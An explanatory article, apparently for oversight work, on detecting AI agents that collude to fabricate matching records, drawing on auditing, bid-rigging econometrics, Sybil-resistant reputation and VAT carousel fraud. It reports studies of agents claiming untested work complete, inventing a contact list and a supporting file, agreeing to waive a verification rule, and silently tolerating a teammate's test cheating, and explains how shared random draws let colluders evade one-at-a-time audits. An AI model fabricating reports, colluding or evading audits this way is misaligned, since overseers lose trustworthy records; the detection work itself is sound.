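# Detecting AI Agents That Collude to Fabricate Corroborating Records

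## What corroborating records are and how collusion corrupts them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools, checks the result and repeats the cycle. Organisations increasingly assign several agents to one job, and the agents leave behind logs, test reports, code reviews and ratings of one another's work. People judge the work from these records because nobody can follow thousands of machine actions as they happen. Matching records look more trustworthy than a single one, but several agents can produce records that agree and are all false, with or without a plan to deceive. Methods for finding such records draw on auditing and tax fraud investigation.

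Suppose a company gives four agents the job of repairing a fault in its payment software. The coding agent changes the code and reports a fix. The testing agent reports that all the tests passed. The reviewing agent approves both reports, and the summarising agent tells the manager that the fault is fixed, tested and reviewed. But the testing agent never ran a test. The test machine keeps an execution log that lists every test it runs and when. None of the four agents can write to that log, and it has no entry for the job.

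This division of labour is ordinary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a software team of architect, coder, tester and reviewer as a standard design. The summarising agent is similar to the one in *ARIA* (2026), a system for testing car infotainment. ARIA's summariser turns the full execution log of each run into a short report with a verdict and a list of steps.

Wholly invented test runs are less common. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. Most of the fourteen set-ups in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. But *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, found nine reports that the record did not support. All nine claimed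 the work was complete, and in four the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that the usual problem is an agent doing something real and then claiming a larger result for it. One agent, for instance, reported "All clean" based on a line that showed only that a run had finished. These findings all concern agents reporting on their own work, whereas in the payment example two other agents vouched for the claim before it reached the manager.

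### Records, corroboration and collusion

A record is any stored statement about what happened, such as a log entry, invoice, test report, review or rating. Corroboration is the support one record gives another by matching it or being consistent with it. Here, the test report corroborates the coding agent's claim, and the approval corroborates both. The overseer is the person or system that judges the agents' work from their records. In this example it is the manager, but it could be another model. An independent record is one that the agents under review could neither write nor alter. Only the execution log at its source qualifies, because the testing agent could alter any copy it pastes into its own report.

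Auditors have long made these distinctions. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through others. It adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Under these rules, the manager learns little from a fifth agent's approval and much more from checking the log directly. Agreement among records deserves less weight the more likely they are to all be wrong together.

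Collusion is coordination between agents that serves them, or an aim they share, and harms the party they answer to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves communication or an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which the parties only watch and match one another. The definition has to include harm because agent teams are meant to coordinate. A coding agent should tell the testing agent what it changed, for example, but the two should not agree on what the test report will contain. Many cases between these two are unclear, and Idowu and colleagues list the boundary among the open problems.

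Most research on collusion between AI systems has dealt with pricing programs that learn to keep prices high and language models that hide messages in innocent-looking text. Agents that collude to fabricate corroborating records put false statements directly into the records the overseer reads and relies on. Price collusion, by contrast, can leave records accurate, and hidden messages conceal the coordination itself.

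Collusion is dangerous to an overseer because many controls assume that the person who checks is separate from the person who acts. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that collusion can lead an auditor who has done everything properly to find false evidence persuasive. Several employees may give the same misleading explanation, or an outside firm colluding with management may send a false confirmation. In carousel fraud, trading firms exploit the same weakness on a far larger scale by creating matching invoices to reclaim tax that nobody paid.

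### Four causes of false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for when two models check a false claim and both accept it. The term also applies easily to records. The reports in the payment example could have resulted from a deliberate agreement to deceive, copying from one false source, the same mistake made separately, or silent tolerance.

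Suppose first that the testing agent tells the reviewing agent it has skipped the tests, and the two agree on what each will write. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied a similar case. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that an agent may accept only after seeing its partner's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and a message could hold only 200, so no agent could accept within the rule, yet the reward favoured acceptance. Cahyono saved 45 pairs that had come to accept anyway. In nine of them, this began with an open agreement in the chat. "Let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", one agent proposed. These nine pairs agreed to waive a rule they could not meet, which is less serious than agreeing to report a test that never ran.

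Agents can copy a claim from one another's records without agreeing to collude. The reviewing agent takes "all tests passed" from the test report, the summarising agent takes it from the review, and the manager receives several documents with a single origin. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

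Rechecking the source would have stopped this early, but agents seem to do it rarely. In the runs examined in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), no agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent submitted its work with the words "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without having fetched any pages itself. Reid and colleagues point to a related weakness, conformity, in which models trained to be agreeable drift towards what the group already appears to believe.

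Agents can also make the same mistake independently. In the payment example, each agent might check for itself, find no error message, and treat that as a pass. Similar models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on multiple-choice questions, and those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among more accurate models, so agreement between better agents is not necessarily more informative.

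Gorbett and colleagues asked fifteen models to judge fixed factual claims and found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. The claims came in pairs with exactly one true claim each, so half were false by design, and the figure is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary work. The more important result for an overseer is that pairing models from different families reduced joint acceptance of false claims by only about one percentage point. Under one method of reading the models' internal activity, two models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families.

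The last form is silent tolerance, in which the reviewing agent notices that no test ran, approves the work anyway, and tells nobody. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put teams of three agents in a shared chat and gave each agent a coding task that it could not solve honestly. In 140 of the teams, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated by writing the expected test answer into its code. Of the 420 agents in these teams, 332 read the message, but agents in only nine teams posted anything. About 30% mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. The two Claude models reported it in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other five models in 0% to 20%.

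Tolerance doesn't explain all of that silence. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five, never opened the message, so its agents had nothing to report. The instructions also told agents not to discuss their own tasks with teammates, which may explain some of the silence in the chat. Cahyono's pairs show tolerance more clearly. In the 36 pairs that made no open agreement, acceptance began when an agent privately relaxed the rule.

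Agents that deliberately agree to deceive are colluding under any definition. Agents that silently tolerate a deception may be colluding tacitly if they gain by it. False records can also agree because agents copied them or made the same mistake, which is not collusion, so detecting false agreement is not enough to show that agents colluded.

The overseer has to tell the causes apart because they call for different responses. *AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error by intent, and the PCAOB cautions that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud. If the testing agent made an honest mistake, asking it to check again may fix the problem. If it has an understanding with the reviewing agent, the same request produces another false record. Labelling every record with its origin exposes copying but does not help with a shared misreading. A reviewing agent built on a different model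 may catch the misreading, but not if it also reads only the test report. The AI Village mixed models from several companies, and the invented list still spread. To counter tolerance, the overseer needs to give the reviewing agent a clear duty to report what it sees and somewhere to report it. The overseer also has to avoid treating a shared mistake as a conspiracy, because that will shut down honest teams.

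The execution log shows that the test report is false, but not what caused the falsehood. To find the cause, the overseer needs to know what the agents sent one another, in what order the records appeared, and which files each agent opened. Intent is even harder to establish. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, by AI Digest, the group that runs the AI Village, covers sixteen models over dozens to hundreds of hours each. It reports many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which an agent expressed an intention to lie in its written reasoning and then lied. An overseer may wait a long time for such an admission, and will usually have to infer intent from the agents' conduct.

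### Graph terms and detection rates

Investigators often draw the dealings between parties as a graph, in which each point is a party and each arrow is something that passes from one party to another. If the arrows are sales or payments, the drawing is called a transaction graph. In a graph of the four agents, an arrow can mean "vouches for". The testing agent then has an arrow to the coding agent, the reviewing agent has arrows to both the coding and testing agents, and the summarising agent has an arrow to the reviewing agent. Every path along these arrows ends at the coding agent.

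If the coding agent then gives the reviewing agent a high rating for reliability, the two agents vouch for each other. The new arrow closes a cycle, which is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. A ring is a group of parties whose transactions or endorsements form a cycle. A cluster is a looser grouping, a set of points with many arrows among themselves and few to other points. If the company ran a hundred agents and these four dealt almost entirely with one another, they would form a cluster.

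Neither a cycle nor a cluster proves collusion by itself. Two honest colleagues who review each other's work form a cycle, and any team assigned to a shared job forms a cluster. A missing arrow can be stronger evidence. If we add the test machine as a fifth point and draw an arrow for every job an agent sends to it, a real test would leave an arrow from the testing agent to the machine. No number of approvals among the four agents can create that arrow.

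Three rates describe how well a detector works. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 sets of records, of which 10 are false, and flags 8 of the false sets and 50 of the 990 honest ones.

The true positive rate is the share of false sets that the detector flags. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

The false positive rate is the share of honest sets that the detector flags. Here it is 50 out of 990, or about 5%.

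Precision is the share of flagged sets that are false. Here it is 8 out of 58, or about 14%, so an investigator would have to clear roughly six honest teams for every false set found.

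## Theory: when agreement between records is evidence

A record supports a claim only to the extent that the record would be less likely to exist if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

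Suppose an honest checker confirms a working repair to the payment software with probability 0.95, and a failed repair with probability 0.10. One confirmation multiplies the odds that the repair works by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If the checkers are independent, meaning that one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, each further confirmation multiplies the odds by 9.5 again. Three confirmations multiply them by about 857, so a manager who began at even odds would end up 99.9% sure that the repair works.

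Now add a 5% chance that all the checkers collude and will confirm the repair whether or not it works. The probability that n checkers all confirm becomes:

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95ⁿ if the repair works
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10ⁿ if it does not

The 0.95 after the plus sign is the chance that nobody colludes. The value of the n reports is the upper expression divided by the lower. For three reports, that is 0.8645/0.05095, or about 17.

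| Agreeing reports | Independent checkers | 1% chance of collusion | 5% chance of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 15 |
| 3 | 857 | 78 | 17 |
| 4 | 8,145 | 81 | 16 |
| 10 | 6 billion | 60 | 12 |

With a 5% chance of collusion, the reports' combined value as evidence, which is the upper expression divided by the lower, can never exceed 20, because the upper cannot exceed 1 and the lower cannot fall below 0.05. This value also declines after the third report, because each extra unanimous report makes collusion a better explanation of the whole set. Ten honest checkers would all confirm a working repair only about 60% of the time, since each sometimes misses one, whereas ten colluders would always do so.

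Adding an independent record can raise the value of agreeing reports above the ceiling. Suppose the execution log has the same error rates as an honest checker and nobody can falsify it as part of the collusion. Adding the log to three agreeing reports raises their value from 17 to about 161. Adding a fourth agent's confirmation instead lowers their value from 17 to 16.

The calculation treats collusion as equally likely whether or not the repair works, but agents probably have more reason to collude when they have something to hide. The ceiling on the reports' likelihood ratio depends only on the chance of collusion behind a false claim. If that chance is 20%, the ratio can never exceed 5, however rarely agents collude over good work. The calculation also assumes that colluders always confirm, so a single refusal to confirm among ten reports would rule out collusion and give an implausible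 likelihood ratio of about 35 million.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. In the experiments it draws on, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one an estimated 13% of the time. The paper's model assumes that a few line-ups are biased, and that in those 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The paper cites a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges condemned him.

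These witnesses are honest, but a faulty line-up affects all of them at once, so the arithmetic applies to copied claims and shared mistakes as well as collusion. Confidence need not fall all the way back to even odds, though. Gunn and colleagues note that if the results of a faulty procedure still depend slightly on the truth, enough reports will eventually raise confidence again.

### Testing bids for independence

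The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the parties are to act together, which cannot be obtained from a single set of agreeing reports. Economists who study bid rigging try to estimate it from the parties' behaviour over many occasions. In a rigged tender, the firms decide who will win, and the others submit "phantom" bids that are deliberately too high. Each phantom bid is a false corroborating record because it makes the winner's price look like the best on offer.

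*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) sets out five conditions that bids from competing firms must meet. In its model, each firm privately estimates its own cost, everyone can observe facts such as each firm's distance from the site, and the lowest bid wins. Two of the conditions are easy to test.

Conditional independence means that, given everything publicly known about costs, one firm's bid does not help predict another's. To test it, the investigator predicts each bid from the public facts and checks whether the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted bids, rise and fall together. The test assumes that the investigator knows every relevant fact the firms share. If two honest firms get the same quote from an asphalt supplier without the investigator's knowledge, their bids will move together anyway. The same problem arises with reviews by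 AI agents. Honest reviewers agree because they are looking at the same work, so only agreement beyond what the work explains is suspicious.

Exchangeability means that costs alone determine bids. If two firms swapped costs, they would swap bids, and a firm would respond to a nearby rival the same way whichever rival it was. Cartel members tend to break this condition by bidding less aggressively against one another than against outsiders. The test assumes that the measured costs capture every real difference between the firms. It also assumes that competition has only one equilibrium, or stable pattern of bidding. Otherwise, honest firms could settle into different patterns for reasons unrelated to cost.

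Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 495 contracts for seal coating, a road maintenance treatment, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. Most pairs of firms passed. Two pairs failed at least one test, and both included the largest firm, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s. These failures were a reason to investigate the firms, but further evidence favored competition. Bajari and Ye asked two industry veterans what profit margins were plausible, and collusion would have implied much higher margins than the veterans believed. The calculated probability of competition was close to 1.

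Passing the test proves even less. Bajari and Ye show that if every firm in a market worked out its competitive bid and then submitted 1.1 times that amount, the bids would meet all five conditions. They also prove that when the public facts never vary, bids from a cartel of some of the firms can look exactly like bids from competitors. Circumstances have to vary for the test to show which facts each firm responds to. An overseer could therefore learn little from the test about a reviewing agent that sees only one kind of job.

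### Collusion that leaves each party looking honest

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger limit on any audit that examines parties one at a time. The paper studies auctions in which the highest bid wins, and splits each bid into a part that an auditor can predict from public information and an unexplained part. The unexplained parts of competitors' bids are independent.

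Their lemma concerns bidders who share a random draw, z, in every round. Each bidder also has a private draw, e, and both draws come from the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The bidder combines them as

√ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × e

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how closely the bidders move together. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the result follows the same bell curve whatever ρ is. Each bidder can convert it into a bid whose distribution is exactly the one that competition would produce, and nobody has to send a message. A test that uses only one bidder's history will therefore flag a colluder exactly as often as an honest bidder. Its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, and more data cannot separate them.

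Collusion can pay even when it leaves the distribution of each bidder's own bids unchanged. Suppose two bidders each bid an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if they bid independently but 1/2 if they always bid the same amount, so the seller loses 1/6 on average.

The lemma requires a fresh shared draw in each round, because a draw that persists across rounds leaves a pattern in each bidder's own series. Even when this condition is met, colluders evade only audits that examine each bidder separately. When Xu and colleagues compared bidders in pairs on the same simulated data, they detected the colluders essentially every time.

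In real markets, pairwise comparison can also flag bidders that lawfully share an operator. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which bidders called builders compete to assemble the next block of transactions. The data included 77,684 bids from 39 builders. In five pairs of bidding identities, the unexplained parts of the bids had correlations of up to 0.992, and the two identities almost never outbid each other. A screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, because the lemma predicts this pattern for colluders. But a single operator ran both identities in each pair, which is lawful and common in that market.

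To wrongly flag no more than 5% of ordinary pairs, the screen would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how strictly the researchers removed identities that appeared to share an operator. Observing pairs for longer does little to lower the threshold. Among 55 pairs with long shared histories, using thirty times as many rounds cut the correlation expected from chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but the level that only 5% of pairs exceeded fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. The correlation comes from how the market operates, so a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the correlation.

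Xu and colleagues therefore propose counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate colluders from lawful single operators. On one day of the Ethereum data, they grouped 40 bidding identities into 23 operators. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each party's share of the time holding the leading bid. Grouping the identities raised the index from 0.066, equivalent to about fifteen bidders with equal shares, to 0.228, equivalent to between four and five.

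The count rests on limited data. Ownership labels exist only for builders that won at least one block, and the test of whether bidding patterns reveal a common owner had only 24 known pairs from six operators. Builders are also not language models, so an overseer cannot use the Ethereum figures to set a threshold for AI agents. The general point still applies, because n in the Bayes calculation should be the number of decision-makers, and four approvals from agents that one party controls may amount to only one report. Counting decision-makers also lets the overseer discount the approvals without first deciding whether anyone colluded.

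### Whether different models are separate witnesses

An overseer who wants several decision-makers might give each checking job to a different language model. Xu and colleagues found some support for this in a bidding experiment. They gave each of twenty models from nineteen developers three different sets of instructions, then ran the sixty resulting agents for 200 rounds at each of several randomness settings. After they controlled for everything the agents could see about each order, the correlation at a low-randomness setting was 0.053 between two agents on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models.

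Unlike bidding, checking usually has a right answer. Spiro (2026), whose results Xu and colleagues cite, measured correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, judging whether a repair works seems more like forecasting than bidding.

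*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, a public ranking of models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer overlapped more, but models from different developers could also overlap heavily. An overseer would count one model from Google and one from the company Writer as two independent sources, because they have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

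The same researchers had one model grade the others. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and it overrated models from its own provider the most. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions where it was mistaken.

These measurements date from 2025, but the 2026 results on Colombian law and on jointly accepted false claims are consistent with them. In the payment example, suppose a second model accepts a failed repair half the time when the first has already accepted it, instead of one time in ten. If it still confirms working repairs 95% of the time, its confirmation multiplies the odds that the repair works by 1.9 instead of 9.5. The 60% on Helm is not an estimate of how often the second model would repeat the first's mistake, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.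 An overseer would have to measure that rate on the actual checking task, using cases with known answers.

### Endorsements from invented identities

Counting decision-makers is harder when one party can create Sybil identities, which are identities that it controls but presents as separate. They can vouch for one another without limit, which matters wherever an overseer relies on ratings, including those that AI agents give each other. A reputation rule scores each party using a graph of who vouches for whom. Cheng and Friedman (2005) investigated which rules can resist Sybil identities in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*.

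Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, restates their main result that a rule is open to Sybil attack if its scores do not change when someone relabels the parties. Such a rule uses only the pattern of arrows. An attacker could surround itself with copies of all the other parties and repeat their arrows among the copies. The graph would then have two matching halves, and the rule would have to give each copy the same score as its original. If some party used to rank above the attacker, one of the attacker's identities would now tie with it. A more elaborate formula does not prevent this if it still treats all parties alike.

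The solution is to treat one party differently. The overseer starts from a party it already trusts and gives each arrow a capacity, which is the amount of trust it can carry. Every other party's score is the maximum flow, the most trust that can travel along the arrows from the trusted party to it. An attacker can add any number of arrows among its Sybil identities, but trust can reach them only through the arrows that honest parties have drawn to the attacker's side.

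Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that under maximum flow, no invented identity can score higher than the attacker or overtake a party that was already ahead of the attacker. But the attacker can still gain from the combined scores of many identities. Suppose trust with a capacity of 1 reaches an attacker, which then vouches fully for a hundred identities. Each of them scores 1, so an overseer who adds up their scores gets 100. Calculating the flow to all hundred at once would cap the total at 1. The method also depends on whom the manager trusts to begin with. If the manager trusts the reviewing agent and that agent vouches for a liar, maximum flow passes the trust on to the liar.

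### Rewarding agreement or checking the truth

Another approach is to give reporters an incentive to be honest. Peer prediction schemes reward each reporter according to how their report compares with others' reports, so the overseer never needs to know the truth. The designers set the rewards so that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning a reporter who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too.

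Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show why such schemes can fail. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort and reveals its quality, or just check its length, which takes no effort and gives every student the same result. If all the students grade by length, they agree perfectly without reading the essays.

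Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that relies only on the reports, without advance knowledge of how the reporters' observations are distributed. Under any such scheme, there are situations in which all the reporters do better by coordinating on the effortless signal than by reporting honestly. This is because the scheme rewards agreement, and the reports don't show whether the reporters agreed about quality or about length. The theorem does not imply that reporters will always coordinate this way, and experiments with people have given mixed results. Participants reported truthfully in some experiments and colluded on uninformative answers in one.

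The alternative is to compare a random share of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator, reward the matches, and pay a fixed amount for all other reports. The share must be large enough that the expected gain from careful work outweighs the effort. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, replacing the fixed amount with rewards from any general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of does not reduce the number of checks needed and may increase it. A student who starts reading while the others grade by length loses the peer reward for agreeing with them, and the checks have to make up for that loss, which doesn't arise under fixed pay because each student's pay is independent of what the others do.

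The proof assumes that the trusted evaluations are unbiased, though they may be noisy, and that checking uses resources but giving rewards, such as grades, does not. It also assumes that reporters care only about their reward and the effort they spend. An AI agent with another reason to deceive might not respond to these incentives. The overseer would then need the checks to detect false records as well as discourage them.

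### Why one correct witness can be enough

Whoever checks the records may also collude. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each computer, or node, keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Every entry includes a digital fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it, and the node signs these fingerprints as it exchanges messages. If the node later changes an entry, its log no longer matches the fingerprints it signed.

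Several other nodes serve as its witnesses. They fetch the log, run a reference copy of the node's software on the recorded inputs, and compare the results with the recorded outputs. One correct witness is enough to expose a faulty node, even if all the others are faulty, because any other node can verify for itself that the signed log contradicts the reference software. Dishonest witnesses cannot frame an honest node because they cannot forge its signature.

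Besides a good witness, this guarantee requires that messages eventually arrive, that each node have a single identity it cannot discard, and that the software always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a replay may differ from the log even when nobody has cheated. There is also no reference copy showing what a correct review would have contained. A witness could still replay the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that runs the tests.

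Even a perfect log can hold false information from outside. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other nodes cannot detect the false report without a second source. In the payment example, a signed log would prove that the testing agent sent the words "all tests passed", but not that any test ran. The system also cannot expose a node that misbehaves towards a silent accomplice if the misconduct never affects what a correct node receives. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) later addressed the separate problem of selfish nodes.

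Haeberlen and colleagues also calculate how many witnesses each node needs. If at most one node in ten is faulty, four witnesses per node keep the chance that any node in a network of 100 has only faulty witnesses to about 1%. A network of 1,000 needs five per node for the same chance. These small numbers are enough only if witnesses fail independently. If they all ran on the same model and shared its faults, the chance that all of a node's witnesses were faulty would stay at one in ten, however many the overseer appointed.

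## Case reports: how carousel fraud builds a false paper trail

In a carousel fraud, a group of firms sells the same goods in a circle and reclaims tax that one of the firms never paid. Each sale leaves an invoice, a payment and an entry in the books of both buyer and seller, and all of them match. Tax authorities in the European Union (EU) have faced the fraud on a large scale since 1993, so court cases and official reports describe how the firms produce matching records and what exposes them.

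### How VAT works

Value added tax (VAT) is a consumption tax that firms collect in stages. Each firm charges VAT on its sales, deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases and sends the difference to the tax authority, as Thomadakis, Giraldo and van der Ende (2026) explain in *The implementation and impact of the VAT reverse charge mechanism*.

Suppose the VAT rate is 20%. A timber merchant sells wood to a furniture maker for 100 plus 20 in VAT, and pays the 20 to the treasury. The furniture maker sells a table to a shop for 150 plus 30. It has collected 30 and paid 20, so it owes 10. The shop sells the table to a family for 200 plus 40, deducts the 30 it paid, and also owes 10. The treasury receives 40 in total, and the family bears the whole tax because it cannot deduct anything.

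Countries generally want to tax goods where people consume them, so they set the VAT rate on exports at zero. An exporter charges its foreign customer no VAT but can still deduct the VAT on its own purchases. If the furniture maker had exported the table, it would have paid 20 in VAT and collected none, and the treasury would have refunded the 20. This is fair as long as the timber merchant has paid that 20 to the treasury.

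Trade between EU countries adds another gap. Andrew and Baer (2023), in the International Monetary Fund guide *How to Combat Value-Added Tax Refund Fraud*, trace carousel fraud to the single market of 1993, which abolished border controls between member states. Since then, a seller has charged no VAT to a registered buyer in another member state. The buyer declares the tax later on its ordinary return and can normally deduct the same amount there, so it pays nothing. It can therefore hold goods on which nobody has yet paid any VAT, and sell them on with VAT added.

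### One turn of the carousel

Suppose a foreign supplier sells a batch of phones for 100, at the zero rate, to a firm in a country with 20% VAT.

1. The buyer is the missing trader. It sells the phones to a buffer for 100 plus 20 VAT, and disappears with the 20.
2. The buffer sells them to a broker for 101 plus 20.20. It has collected 20.20 and paid 20, so it pays the treasury 0.20.
3. The broker exports the phones for 102 at the zero rate. It has paid 20.20 in VAT and collected none, so it claims a refund of 20.20.
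4. The foreign supplier buys the phones back for 102 and can start again.

| Firm | Pays for the phones | Receives for the phones | VAT return | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing trader | 100 | 120 | Owes 20, pays nothing | 20 |
| Buffer | 120 | 121.20 | Pays 0.20 | 1 |
| Broker | 121.20 | 102 | Reclaims 20.20 | 1 |
| Foreign supplier | 102 | 100 | None | −2 |

The treasury takes in 0.20 and pays out 20.20, so it loses 20, which is what the four firms gain between them. Sending the same phones around the carousel ten times would cost it 200.

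The European Commission's 2004 definition, which Toma (2014) quotes in *VAT Carousel Fraud in the EU*, puts the loss at the VAT that the broker paid to the missing trader. With a buffer in between, the corresponding amount is the 20 that the buffer paid. Some accounts count the loss twice. *EU CYBER VAT* (Di Nicola, Flor and colleagues, 2025) describes a double loss, because the missing trader keeps the tax and the broker then gets a refund. But the treasury would have paid that refund in an honest chain too, and the missing trader's 20 would have covered most of it.

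Every sale in the example appears at the same price in the seller's books and the buyer's. The buffer's tax return is correct, and the broker paid 20.20 in VAT and exported the phones. The treasury's own receipts are an independent record, and they show no payment of 20 from the missing trader. But the broker's refund claim relies on an invoice from the buffer, which has paid its tax. An auditor has to go back one more sale to find the missing payment, and the ring can lengthen that search by adding buffers.

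### Who takes part

The missing trader is usually a company with little more than a VAT number. Andrew and Baer write that it often registers only to steal the VAT. Toma calls it a paper company, because a tax authority that pursues the debt finds nobody, or only the names of people who do not exist. The buffers make small profits and pay small amounts of tax, so each looks like an ordinary trader. The broker turns the unpaid tax into cash by claiming the refund. Conduit companies abroad, such as the foreign supplier in the example, take the goods back and send them round again.

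The organisers rarely trade in the chain themselves, according to Andrew and Baer, and some live outside the EU. A transaction graph may therefore omit the people who planned the fraud, even if it contains every firm that issued an invoice. Freight forwarders and warehouses may also profit from the traffic without buying or selling the goods.

Accounts differ on how many of the traders know about the fraud, and the invoices look the same whether they know or not. Andrew and Baer hold that the traders in a chain are usually aware of the fraud, because someone set up the whole chain to commit it. Di Nicola and colleagues allow that some or all of the buffers may be honest, and that even the broker may be unaware. An honest broker would still have a reason to join the chain, because a missing trader that keeps the VAT can sell below the market price.

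Some missing-trader frauds have no ring. In acquisition fraud, the missing trader sells to a buffer, the buffer sells to a genuine wholesaler, and the goods end up in shops. The treasury loses the VAT the missing trader collected, but nobody exports the goods or claims a refund. The missing trader often has no premises, so a lorry may take the goods straight to the wholesaler while only the invoices pass through the missing trader. Someone who searched the transactions for cycles would find none, but might notice that the lorry and the invoices took different routes.

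Invoice mills are bogus companies that supply no goods. They sell fictitious invoices to other businesses, which use them to reduce their VAT bills or inflate their refunds. Andrew and Baer describe a Hungarian case from 2009 in which one mill sold invoices to about 80 companies and cost the state about $10 million. Latvia's tax authority calculated that 36% of the firms claiming refunds in the first half of 2010 had used fictitious transactions. Their false claims made up 9.5% of the refunds by value.

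Fraudsters also create physical evidence to support false papers. Customs officers have opened containers that supposedly held machine tools for export and found scrap metal of exactly the same weight. In an investigation called Supernova, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) found smartphone boxes full of stones, allegedly there to make it look as if the firms had shipped goods to one another. An officer who only weighed the container of scrap would have produced an accurate record that supported a false invoice, because the fraudsters had chosen what was weighed.

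### Contra-trading

The broker's refund claim is the most exposed point of a carousel, because tax authorities select large claims for checking and can delay payment while they trace the goods. Andrew and Baer think fraudsters probably introduced contra-trading in response to such delays. It uses a second chain of trades to cancel out the broker's claim. Their example, set in the UK when it was still an EU member, involves two brokers and three transactions. With illustrative amounts and VAT at 20%, it works as follows:

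- **Transaction A:** Broker 1 buys goods for £1 million plus £200,000 VAT, at the end of a chain that began with a missing trader, and exports them at the zero rate. If it did nothing else, it would claim a refund of £200,000.
- **Transaction B:** Broker 1 buys other goods of the same value from another member state, free of VAT. It sells them in the UK for £1 million plus £200,000 VAT to a buffer, which sells them to Broker 2.
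- **Transaction C:** Broker 2 exports these goods at the zero rate and claims back the VAT it paid, or uses it to reduce a tax bill.

Broker 1 can deduct £200,000 for transaction A and owes £200,000 for transaction B, so it files a return for zero. A check for large refund claims will miss it. The treasury still loses the £200,000 that the missing trader kept, but the refund now goes to Broker 2.

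Broker 2's claim may also attract an audit. An auditor who traces Broker 2's purchases back will reach Broker 1, which has declared all the tax it charged on that sale. This second chain contains no missing trader, so it passes inspection if the auditor examines it separately from the first. To find the missing trader, the auditor would have to look at Broker 1's other purchases, which involve different goods and different suppliers.

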